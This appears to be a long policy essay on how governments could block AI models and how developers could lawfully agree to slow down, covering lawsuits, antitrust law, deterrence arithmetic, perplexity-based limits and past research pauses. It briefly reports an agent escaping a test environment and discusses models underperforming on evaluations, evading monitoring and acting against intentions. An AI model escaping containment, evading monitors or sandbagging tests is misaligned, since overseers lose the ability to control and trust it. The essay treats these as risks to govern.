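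Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. Under her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a company claiming retaliation must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for that response. The government can still win if it proves that it would have done the same thing anyway.

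Lin found that it would not have. Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon gave the company a top-secret facility clearance. Officials first mentioned a supply-chain risk after the dispute became public, and in their main memorandum they complained about Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The day after the designation became final, the official who had written that memorandum told Anthropic that the two sides were very close to a deal.

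The judge also found that the Pentagon should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond. Anthropic could then have corrected the memorandum's warning that it could disable Claude during a military operation, because it had no access to models after the Pentagon had installed them. Lin also did not think the company fit the statute's definition of a supply-chain risk, which concerns sabotage and similar subversion by an adversary, not open disagreement about a contract. The government conceded that no law supported Hegseth's ban on unrelated business with Anthropic.

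The D.C. Circuit, by contrast, sided with the Pentagon under the other procurement law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In April it refused to suspend the designation while the case proceeded. On 25 September it ruled 2–1 that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding that continued use of Claude posed a national security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority also found no constitutional violation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

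The Pentagon has a stronger case about future models, because a supplier that disapproves of some lawful military uses might train its next model to resist them without the Pentagon noticing. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argued that Lin gave too little weight to this uncertainty. Two of the D.C. Circuit judges made a similar point at the hearing in May, and one called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But this uncertainty applies to every frontier model, and the government had conceded in California that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than its competitors'. The Pentagon's remaining ground is its distrust of Anthropic, which is a reasonable basis for choosing another supplier but a poor one for calling the company a threat to national security.

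In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The request was still undecided on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it.

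The September ruling would give the government only limited help in defending a market block, because it concerned what the Pentagon and its contractors could use. The government has more freedom as a customer than as a regulator. Officials could not justify a ban on public sales of Claude by saying that the military needed a supplier it trusted.

The requirement of fair process may matter more. In August 2026, in a case brought by the Chinese company Hesai, the D.C. Circuit held that the Pentagon should have given the company notice, its unclassified evidence and a chance to reply before labelling it a Chinese military company. An agency can skip these steps if it shows a genuine emergency. A jailbreak that attackers were already using might qualify, but the government would have to explain the urgency. Hesai won only a partial victory, because the court left the label in place while the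 Pentagon reconsidered.

### The Legion lawsuit

Anthropic never sued over the June export order, but one of its customers did. Legion LegalTech, an American company with developers in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order cancelled (Stanciuc, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*, 2026). Legion argued that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, which was essential to its product, and that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5*, 2026).

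A customer who sues the government faces obstacles that a developer does not. Anthropic itself switched the models off, so Legion, as a customer, must show that the government caused its loss. Legion therefore stressed in its complaint that Anthropic had acted only under threat of enforcement (Hale, 2026, *'Way out of line'*). The government could answer that it never told Anthropic to cut off Americans, but it could not say that about Legion's Canadian staff.

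Timing is a bigger problem. The Commerce Department lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, and courts normally dismiss a case once there is nothing left for them to stop. They make an exception for government acts that are likely to recur but end before a lawsuit can finish. An 18-day order seems to fit, but Legion would also have to show that it was likely to suffer the same harm again. No court appears to have ruled on the order's legality.

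### When a request becomes coercion

Officials can also block a model by asking the developer to hold it back. The government may try to persuade a company, but it may not use threats to suppress speech. *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) concerned New York's financial regulator, Maria Vullo, who urged insurers to stop working with the gun lobby after a school shooting in Florida. The NRA alleged that she had privately offered to overlook unrelated violations by the insurer Lloyd's if it cut ties with gun groups. The Supreme Court unanimously held that this would be unconstitutional if true.

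Judges look at the official's wording, the official's power over the company, whether the company understood the message as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences. If an official asks Tarn to delay Heron by two weeks and explains a newly discovered flaw, that is persuasion. If the official adds that the Commerce Department has a letter ready, the request starts to look like an order.

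The White House's request to OpenAI over GPT-5.6 falls between these cases. The offices that made it do not run export controls, and nobody has published evidence of an explicit threat. But they made the request while Fable 5 was offline, and OpenAI would have known what the Commerce Department could do.

*Vullo* would still be difficult to use here because it protects speech. A court would have to accept that releasing a model is speech, or that officials were punishing the company for its views. *Vullo* would fit better if officials disliked a model's answers or its developer's politics and therefore pressed Amazon or Google to stop hosting it. Lin cited *Vullo* for the principle that going after a company's business relationships can be a way for the government to suppress speech.

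Someone also has to sue before a court can enforce these limits, and a developer that needs the government's goodwill may prefer to wait two weeks. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that social media users could not sue over official pressure on platforms because they had not shown that the pressure, rather than the platforms' own policies, caused their losses. A bank that officials left out of the GPT-5.6 preview would have to prove the same kind of causation.

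### Whether a state can bar a model

States do not need permission from Congress to ban a dangerous product within their borders. New York's legislature tried to ban dangerous AI models in the original version of the RAISE Act. The same First Amendment and fair-process limits would apply, and a state would also have to avoid conflict with federal law.

Congress can override state law expressly, as the FRONTIER Act would. Federal law can also override a state law without an express clause if the two conflict. In 2014 Massachusetts banned Zohydro, an opioid painkiller that the FDA had approved, and a federal judge blocked the ban because it undermined the FDA's decision. No federal agency approves AI models, so a state ban on Heron would not contradict a federal approval. If Congress created a licensing system, a state ban on a licensed model would be much more vulnerable to a court challenge.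 President Trump's December 2025 executive order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot cancel those laws by itself.

The Constitution's Commerce Clause also limits how far a state can burden trade with other states. California could not ban Texan models while allowing equally risky Californian ones. A ban that treated both alike would have a good chance of surviving a legal challenge after *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). In that case, the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, even though almost all the farms affected were in other states and producers complained that they would have to change their methods nationwide.

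Tarn could make a similar complaint if it could not separate Californian users from others and had to shut Heron down everywhere. *Ross* suggests that such side effects do not automatically make a state law invalid, but the justices disagreed about how to weigh a heavy burden on trade against a law's local benefits. Developers can also usually restrict a service by location well enough to comply. California would have much more trouble defending a law that restricted what Tarn could train or use in its Texas offices.

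Montana came closest to a complete ban on a digital service when it passed a law against TikTok in 2023. A federal judge blocked the law before it took effect. He found that it probably violated the First Amendment and the Commerce Clause, and that Montana was interfering in foreign policy because its main concern was China. A state that banned Heron for helping people attack water plants would have a more convincing local interest than one that banned a Chinese model for being Chinese.

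### Which designs are most exposed

The legally safest design would be a federal statute that let a court restrict a hosted model after it failed a defined cyber or biological test. Congress would have granted the power, the test would measure abilities instead of opinions, and the developer would get a hearing. Limiting Heron to water utilities and security firms would be easier to defend than a complete ban, because it would restrict fewer harmless uses. Federal departments would also face little legal risk if they declined to buy untested models, as long as they did not punish companies for using those models in other work.

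Requiring approval before release is more vulnerable to a free-speech challenge than withdrawing a model afterward, because every developer must get permission, including those whose models are harmless. Withdrawal raises more due process questions, because the developer loses an existing business. Mark and Scher advise legislators to define what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. A ban on publishing weights has a stronger safety argument than a block on a hosted service, but it is riskier in court because it is more like the rules in *Bernstein*.

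An order is easiest to challenge in court when it relies on an old law, targets a single developer that has recently criticised the government, and comes without a hearing or published reasons. The June order had several of these features. But a legally weak order can still be effective if nobody can get a ruling in time. Export law shields such orders from ordinary judicial review, and the developer loses customers while it fights the order. A careful statute would give developers more ways to sue than an order sent by letter does, so officials who want to act quickly have a reason not to ask Congress for one.

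## Agreements among developers to slow down, and competition law

If the US government blocked Heron, Tarn's rivals could keep training more capable models. Slowing the whole industry would require several companies to hold back at once, and competition law makes it risky for them to agree to do so among themselves.

### Why a developer may refuse to slow down alone

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pause unilaterally if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Anthropic chose the trigger, ran the tests and decided when it could resume, and no outsider could enforce the promise. The company removed that commitment in February 2026.

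In June the Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, published an essay on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors. As Felstead (2026) recounted in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, the Institute warned that if one company paused alone, this would mostly change who led and might let the least cautious developers catch up. But Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same.

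Suppose Tarn has one serious rival, Corrin. The table shows what Tarn's business is worth to it, in billions of dollars, after subtracting what Tarn expects to lose from accidents.

| | Corrin slows down | Corrin continues |
|---|---|---|
| Tarn slows down | 40 | 15 |
| Tarn continues | 50 | 30 |

Tarn would earn more if both companies slowed down (40) than if both continued (30). But whatever Corrin does, Tarn earns more by continuing. If Corrin faces the same payoffs, the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which both continue and each earns 30 when it could have earned 40.

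The problem is easier if Tarn fears an accident enough that racing ahead alone would be worth only 35 to it. Tarn would then have no reason to break a joint slowdown and would only need to know that Corrin was keeping to it. Anthropic's statement in June suggests that it sees itself in this position. Its rivals cannot check whether that is true, so they may still want a penalty for cheating.

Companies sometimes pause alone for a short time. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a test environment, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI said the pause had "a real competitive cost". A company can probably accept that disadvantage while it repairs a specific fault, but a year of waiting for safety research to catch up would be much harder to justify to investors.

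### When the threat of exclusion is enough

A government can change the calculation by excluding any developer that breaks the agreement from its market. Let p be the chance that inspectors catch the breach, V the value of the market the developer would lose, and g its gain from breaking the pause. The expected penalty is p × V, so a developer that cares only about money will comply if

p × V > g.

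Detection does not have to be perfect to deter cheating if the market is valuable enough. In the table, Tarn gains 10 by continuing while Corrin slows down, so g = 10. If Tarn would lose 30 by being excluded from the market, then V = 30, and the chance of detection, p, must be above one third for Tarn to comply. At a one-in-four chance, the expected penalty is 7.5 and Tarn cheats, while at a one-in-two chance it is 15 and Tarn complies.

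The formula assumes that the government will carry out its threat. If Tarn thinks the chance of that is only one half, detection has to work more than two thirds of the time. If Tarn thinks the chance is below one third, no inspection can be good enough. After Trump declined to enforce the TikTok ban, a developer might reasonably doubt that a government would cut its own citizens off from a popular model.

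Inspectors can also wrongly accuse a compliant developer. If such a developer has a 10 per cent chance of being excluded by mistake, complying is worth less to it, and the required detection rate rises from 33 to 43 per cent. A sensitive test that produces many false alarms could therefore weaken the agreement.

V and g can also change. A penalty that arrives two years after the breach deters less, and if Tarn values it at 20 instead of 30, p has to exceed one half. A longer pause raises g, because the cheat has more time to pull ahead. If Tarn believed that one secret training run would give it a lead worth 40, even certain exclusion from a market worth 30 would not stop it. A developer with few customers in the market also has little to lose from exclusion, so the agreement is only as strong as the member that depends least on that market.

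Much of the effort therefore goes into raising p. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators permanent access to the company similar to an employee's, as bank supervisors sometimes have. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for the others. The evaluators could notice a hidden training run from its staffing or budget, and inspections of data centres and chips could add further evidence.

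### How competition law treats an agreed delay

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US competition statute, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between rivals by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds as illegal *per se*, without letting the companies justify them. As Felstead explained, an agreement to limit output is a standard example, and a joint pause is in form an agreement to stop making and selling new products.

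The equivalent European rule, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, names agreements that limit technical development. The Commission can fine each participant up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, compared with 3 per cent for breaking the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. A company can defend an agreement by showing that it brings technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves substantial competition in place. This would be easier to show for a six-month delay to one dangerous ability than for an open-ended pause by every leading developer.

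In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued the four largest American carmakers and their trade association. The companies had presented their cooperation, which included sharing patents, as a joint effort to clean the air. The department alleged that they had used it since 1953 to avoid competing over pollution controls, and that they had agreed to tell California that exhaust devices could not be ready before the 1967 models. After the state approved devices from independent manufacturers, the carmakers offered exhaust devices for the 1966 models. They settled the lawsuit in autumn 1969, promising to stop the alleged conduct without admitting wrongdoing.

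In a similar case half a century later, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million in July 2021 for an agreement with Daimler. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel. Engineers from the three groups had met for years to discuss AdBlue, a liquid that removes nitrogen oxides from diesel exhaust. They agreed on the size of the tanks that hold it, and so avoided competing to clean exhaust better than the law required. It was the first time the Commission had found a cartel solely on the basis of limits to technical development, without price fixing or market division.

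In both cases the companies held back a technology that would have protected the public, whereas AI developers would be holding back one that might endanger it. But American courts may not accept that difference as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had forbidden its members to compete on price before a client chose an engineer. It argued that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court called this argument a "frontal assault" on the policy of the Sherman Act, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition and only Congress could make an exception.

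Felstead thought a court might be more lenient about a pause triggered by a failed safety test, since the danger from frontier AI falls mostly on people who are not customers. A company would still be taking a large risk, because private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses and each member of an illegal agreement can be liable for the whole amount. If a delay cost ten million subscribers $20 each, the companies could owe $600 million. State attorneys general can also sue, whatever federal officials think of the agreement.

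The law allows some cooperation on safety. In the diesel case, the Commission told the carmakers that they could set quality standards for AdBlue and standardise the filler neck. AI developers could similarly agree on how to measure the seriousness of a jailbreak. They would run a much greater legal risk if they agreed not to release any model above a certain score until January.

The design of a pause also affects the legal risk. Felstead discussed a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous abilities, and others then stop work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, there is no agreement to challenge. If they sign a contract, a court could treat it as an illegal limit on output. An arrangement in which each company contracts separately with the same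 auditor falls somewhere between the two. Commitments, inspections and penalties for leaving make p × V larger, but they also increase the legal risk because they are good evidence of an agreement.

Four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini have already filed a proposed class action over an alleged slowdown, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. They filed it six days after Amodei published his essay on 12 September. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had responded favourably in public on the day the essay appeared. The subscribers accept that each company may slow down by itself, but argue that an agreement to do so makes their subscriptions less valuable. They also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several developers acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally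 slow" their work.

The claim looks difficult to prove on the published facts. Publicly supporting an essay falls short of committing to delay a particular model, and the companies have kept releasing new models. But a lawsuit can be costly even if it fails, and it gives company lawyers a reason to keep executives from discussing the pace of development with rivals.

### Lawful ways to slow down together

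The simplest solution is for Congress to require the slowdown, because a company that stops training to comply with a statute is not conspiring with anyone. Felstead considered this the cleanest route, but unlikely in the near term. A valid agency order has much the same effect. The developers may lobby together for such a law, because the Supreme Court has protected joint lobbying since 1961. The plaintiffs in the September lawsuit also accept that joint lobbying is protected.

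Informal encouragement from officials gives much less protection. In 1940 a group of oil companies defended a scheme to support petrol prices by arguing that federal officials had known about and approved it. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the officials had no power to grant an exemption that Congress had not authorised. The White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. If it similarly asked five developers to agree on a six-month delay, the developers could still face lawsuits.

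A company can also describe its plan to the Justice Department in advance and request a business review letter, in which the department says whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the department promised to answer urgent requests within seven days. The letter does not bind courts or private plaintiffs, and the department can later change its position. This process would suit an agreement among developers to use a shared test better than an agreement to pause development.

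Most of the competition lawyers and economists quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, though many of them wanted guidance of this kind. One warned that industries have long used safety to justify standards that restrict competition. Another thought the competition agencies should not weigh safety against competition, and that *Professional Engineers* might forbid them to. If so, the Justice Department could approve a plan because it did little harm to competition, but not because it made a catastrophe less likely.

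Some proposals would create a narrow statutory exemption from competition law. Lawfare suggested basing it on the existing exemption that lets companies share information about cyber threats. That would help developers warn each other about a jailbreak or an escape, which they can do without agreeing on when to release a model.

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act goes further by allowing companies to make "voluntary agreements" at the government's invitation and giving them a defence against US competition claims for what they do under those agreements. The President, or an official acting for him, must first find a possible direct threat to national defence, which the Act defines broadly enough to include protecting critical infrastructure. The Attorney General must also find that nothing less harmful to competition would achieve the agreement's purpose. The government publishes the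 agreement, runs the meetings and keeps records of them. The agreement expires after five years unless officials renew it.

FEMA, the federal disaster agency, used section 708 during the pandemic. It held a public meeting on a draft agreement in May 2020, and the agreement, which covered making and distributing medical supplies, took effect on 17 August. FEMA then wrote separate plans for particular goods, starting with protective equipment such as masks and gowns. Under these plans, rival manufacturers and distributors could discuss shortages and where to send supplies, with federal officials present. Without the agreement, a discussion between competitors about who would supply which hospital could have looked like an illegal division of the market.

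The pandemic agreement shows that the government can set up this kind of legal protection in about three months. It is a weaker precedent for an agreement to slow AI development, because FEMA was trying to get more goods to hospitals and an AI agreement would hold products back. The government could argue that swarms of agents breaking into outside systems threaten critical infrastructure, and that a joint delay gives defenders time. No court has had to decide whether section 708 covers such an agreement.

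Such an agreement would also be voluntary. If Tarn withdrew after three months to train Heron's successor, section 708 would not penalise it, so V would be zero unless another law excluded Tarn from a market. The defence applies only under American law, so the Commission could still fine the participants under Article 101. The agreement would also need a president who wanted it. Huamani reported that Trump rejected the calls for regulation in September and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy".

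Developers disagree about how much permission they need. Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain conversations about safety, while Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before starting work. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thought that existing law allowed more coordination than the waiver debate suggested. They can all be right, because many forms of shared tests and warnings are lawful, while a binding delay probably requires government involvement.

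### Proposals to limit the pace

A pause needs a trigger, a way to measure whether a developer has reached it, a penalty for ignoring it, and a rule for when the pause ends. OpenAI's proposal is strongest on measurement. On 22 November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and called for industry-wide limits based partly on that measure (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*).

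A model assigns a probability to every word that might come next. If it typically gives the actual next word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is eight, as though it were choosing among eight equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity. Researchers usually work with the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. Developers measure it after pretraining, when a model learns from huge amounts of text, and before reinforcement learning, when rewards teach it to solve problems and behave as an assistant.

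Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, developed the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing. Constantin noted that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

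OpenAI's plan therefore has an outline of a trigger and an end date that depends on progress in safety, but no enforcement. With V at zero in the formula, no amount of honest measurement gives a developer a reason to stop at the limit. Moral pressure and fear of an accident might give it some reason to stop, but both were already present before the proposal.

Developers can measure a model's perplexity before they finish it, and Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, says this helps to forecast how strong the finished model will be. A METR commentator quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* thought perplexity a better yardstick than computing power, because much of the recent acceleration comes from using chips more efficiently. A limit on perplexity could cover a stronger model that stayed under a FLOP threshold.

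On 4 December, Kaplan (2026) replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's loss figures and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but listed three drawbacks to using loss as a limit. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives the figures behind these drawbacks.

Loss does not measure what a model learns from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had nearly the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capabilities. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score, 137 to 149. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

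A developer could also make the number look worse on purpose. Kaplan thought a developer could, at almost no cost, adjust its training so that the loss rose while the model remained just as capable. An outside evaluator could make this harder by measuring the loss on text kept secret from the developer, but would still have to establish that the developer had not made the model underperform on the test.

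Finally, Kaplan objects that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents. So a badly designed slowdown could increase the danger it was meant to reduce.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress would continue under a cap on perplexity. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, scores on a combined index of benchmarks rose about 52 per cent as fast as at the open-weight frontier (range 35 to 75 per cent). If the same held for the leading closed models, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov was unsure that it would hold, especially once companies under a cap put all their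 effort into improvements that don't lower perplexity. Halving the pace would still give safety researchers far more time than they have now.

Kaplan proposed tracking three more things alongside loss: the finished model's abilities, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These would close the largest gap in OpenAI's yardstick, which is that tracking loss alone could miss o3. They are also harder to turn into a single limit, because a model might do well on one measure and badly on another, and the companies would have to agree in advance which results would require them to stop. Kaplan's reply improves the measurement but adds no penalty for breaking a limit.

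Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, also wanted closer attention to monitoring and to the share of AI development done by AI. The second is closest to Anthropic's main worry. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the principles for legislation in Amodei's follow-up essay in November included a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. A statute could be enforced, unlike a company's own pledge, and developers would not break competition law by doing what it required.

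The most far-reaching statutory approach is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with one of several listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. It would bind every developer in the United States at once, so none would have to trust the others to slow down, and they would not need an exemption from competition law to comply.

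Measurement is difficult because a precursor trait has to appear early enough to give a warning but not so early that harmless systems have it too. The *Reason* magazine article "Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI" argued in November that the bill fails the second requirement. If current models already have a listed trait, the trigger acts like an order to withdraw products that people use every day. That same month, Casar described a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement as a priority for the next Congress. It would affect far fewer existing products, but officials would have to look inside the companies to enforce it.

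The end of a statutory pause is also hard to design. A pause with a fixed end date may expire before anyone has learned to monitor the models. One that lasts until an official declares the technology safe may never end, because the official would have the same reason to be too cautious as a drug regulator. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders avoid this by lapsing after 90 days unless there is a new finding, and a legislature could make a general pause lapse in a similar way after a longer period.

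### Whether a joint slowdown protects the leaders

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive, Amodei, proposed slowing down to allow time to make AI safe. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request for a competition exemption "a ruse". Members of both parties and the agencies that would have to grant the exemption are also suspicious. Senator Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one, and the Trump administration described the companies' request as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

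AI companies spend enormous sums training each new model, mostly because their rivals are training one too. If they all agreed to wait a year, they could save that money and keep selling their existing models. Companies in an ordinary cartel gain in much the same way, by sparing each other the expense of competing. OpenAI's own essay acknowledges that competition gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power.

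Whether a slowdown keeps newcomers behind depends on what it limits. Suppose Tarn's best model scores 170 on some index and a newcomer's scores 150. If the rule caps scores at 175, the newcomer can nearly catch up while Tarn waits. If the rule limits everyone to ten points of progress a year, Tarn keeps its 20-point lead while the rule lasts. A cap on the frontier therefore protects the leaders less than a limit on the rate of progress does, and they could even lose their lead under it.

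That reply does not resolve the objection that complying is expensive. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* argued that a ten-person start-up could not manage rules designed for a company of Anthropic's size. A rule that applied only to developers near the cap would spare the start-up. Like the thresholds in the FRONTIER Act, though, it would still burden a company about to catch up with the leaders.

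Felstead, who wants a lawful way to pause, agreed that competition officials were right to be suspicious and that AI developers should get no general exemption. A section 708 agreement would address some of the concern, because officials would attend the meetings and the public could read the terms. A statute would address more of it, because the companies would not choose the limit themselves. The statute could also require them to admit any newcomer on equal terms and forbid them to discuss prices or customers. Developers who want time for safety research, and not protection from rivals, should be willing to accept those conditions.

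## Past pauses in research and industry

Supporters of an AI slowdown often point to the 1975 conference at Asilomar, California, where biologists met to decide whether to end a pause in their own research. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* cites it as a precedent for the institute's 2023 call to stop training larger AI models. Scientists and governments have also paused nuclear tests, offshore drilling and work on dangerous viruses.

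| Pause | Who called it | What stopped | Who could enforce it | How others knew | Length | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene splicing, 1974–75 | 11 biologists | two types of experiment | nobody formally | small field, open publication | 7 months | a vote to resume with safeguards |
| Bird flu, 2012–13 | 39 flu researchers | work on making the virus more contagious | nobody formally | small field | 1 year | the researchers' own decision |
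| Dangerous viruses, 2014–17 | White House | new federal funding for some experiments | funding agencies | grant paperwork | 3 years 2 months | a new review policy |
| Nuclear tests, 1958–61 | US, Britain, Soviet Union | all tests | nobody | fallout and seismic detectors | 2 years 10 months | Soviet tests |
| Offshore drilling, 2010 | US Interior Department | new deepwater wells | the department, through permits | rigs in plain view | 4½ months | new safety rules |
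| AI training, 2023 | Future of Life Institute | nothing | nobody | – | – | – |

### Recombinant DNA

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning an experiment that could have put genes from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in hamsters. Another scientist phoned to object, and Berg postponed the experiment. Two years later a new technique made it easy to join DNA from almost any two organisms. Worried biologists asked the US National Academy of Sciences to study the risks of this "recombinant DNA", and the Academy gave the job to Berg.

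In July 1974, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974) asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself, such as the small rings of DNA found in bacteria. The letter's 11 signatories admitted that they were acting on potential rather than demonstrated risks, and that some worthwhile research would have to wait. They included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had developed the new technique and had as much to lose from a delay as anyone. The signatories asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, to prepare guidelines, and called for an international meeting early the next year. From the start, therefore, the pause had a narrow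 scope and an approximate date for reconsidering it.

The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the moratorium as "universally observed". *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a case study for an AI safety organisation, attributes this mostly to informal social pressure. Scientists also feared that the government would regulate them if they did not regulate themselves. But informal pressure did not always work, even in this field. According to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991), NIH scientists in the early 1970s shared certain hazardous viruses only with colleagues who signed an agreement to take precautions, and a number of them broke it.

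About 150 scientists met at Asilomar in February 1975. On the last morning they voted overwhelmingly that work should proceed with safeguards and that "the pause is over". Four or five people voted against the final statement. They included Cohen, who objected that he had not seen the exact wording, and James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter but now wanted research to resume without such detailed restrictions.

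The organisers' *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of risk with matching precautions, from lab coats for the lowest to airlocks and showers for the highest. A few experiments still had to wait, such as those using DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. An NIH committee adopted the conference's provisional statement as interim rules the day after the meeting ended, and the full guidelines followed in July 1976. The NIH paid for most of this research, so it could cut off funding to a laboratory that disobeyed. It relaxed the rules substantially from the end of 1978, as scientists learned that the dangers were small.

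Historians and participants disagree about how successful this was. Grace concludes that the feared hazards were almost non-existent, and doubts whether the scientists would have given up a large part of their field if the evidence of danger had been stronger but still uncertain. Scientists tended to think that their own experiments were safe and other people's were not. Berg later argued that early caution had helped the technology succeed. In *Asilomar Goes Underground*, Scheffler (2025) found that local rules around Boston helped the biotechnology industry grow there. Hurlbut (2025) considers self-regulation a poor model in *Taking responsibility* because it eventually bred public distrust.

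Some Europeans suspected the Americans' motives at the time. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) quotes a Swiss biologist who had heard the complaint that the Americans were creating a "closed shop", in which they could build on their own early results while the moratorium held everyone else back. Critics made much the same complaint about Amodei's proposal to slow AI development.

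The organisers of Asilomar kept biological weapons off the agenda, although one of their own working groups wanted a treaty against military use of the technique. By then the Soviet Union had already started a secret programme to develop biological weapons with recombinant DNA, according to Cobb (2025) in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*. Soviet scientists attended the conference, and one of them spoke at the end about an undivided scientific community. Their Western colleagues had no way of knowing whether Soviet military laboratories ran any of the deferred experiments in 1974, so "universally observed" can only describe the scientists who published their work.

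### Dangerous viruses

In 2011 two research groups altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. H5N1 rarely infects people but often kills those it does infect. In January 2012 flu researchers agreed to stop such work for 60 days while governments and scientists discussed it, but the pause lasted about a year. When the researchers ended it, they said laboratories in countries without rules for the work, including the United States, should keep waiting.

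The US government called the next pause itself. In 2014 federal laboratories had several accidents with dangerous germs, including one that may have exposed dozens of workers to anthrax. On 17 October the White House announced a halt to new funding for certain "gain-of-function" experiments, which give a pathogen new abilities. Officials wanted time to assess the risks and benefits, according to NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014). A statement from HHS, the US health department, limited the pause to projects that scientists could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals.

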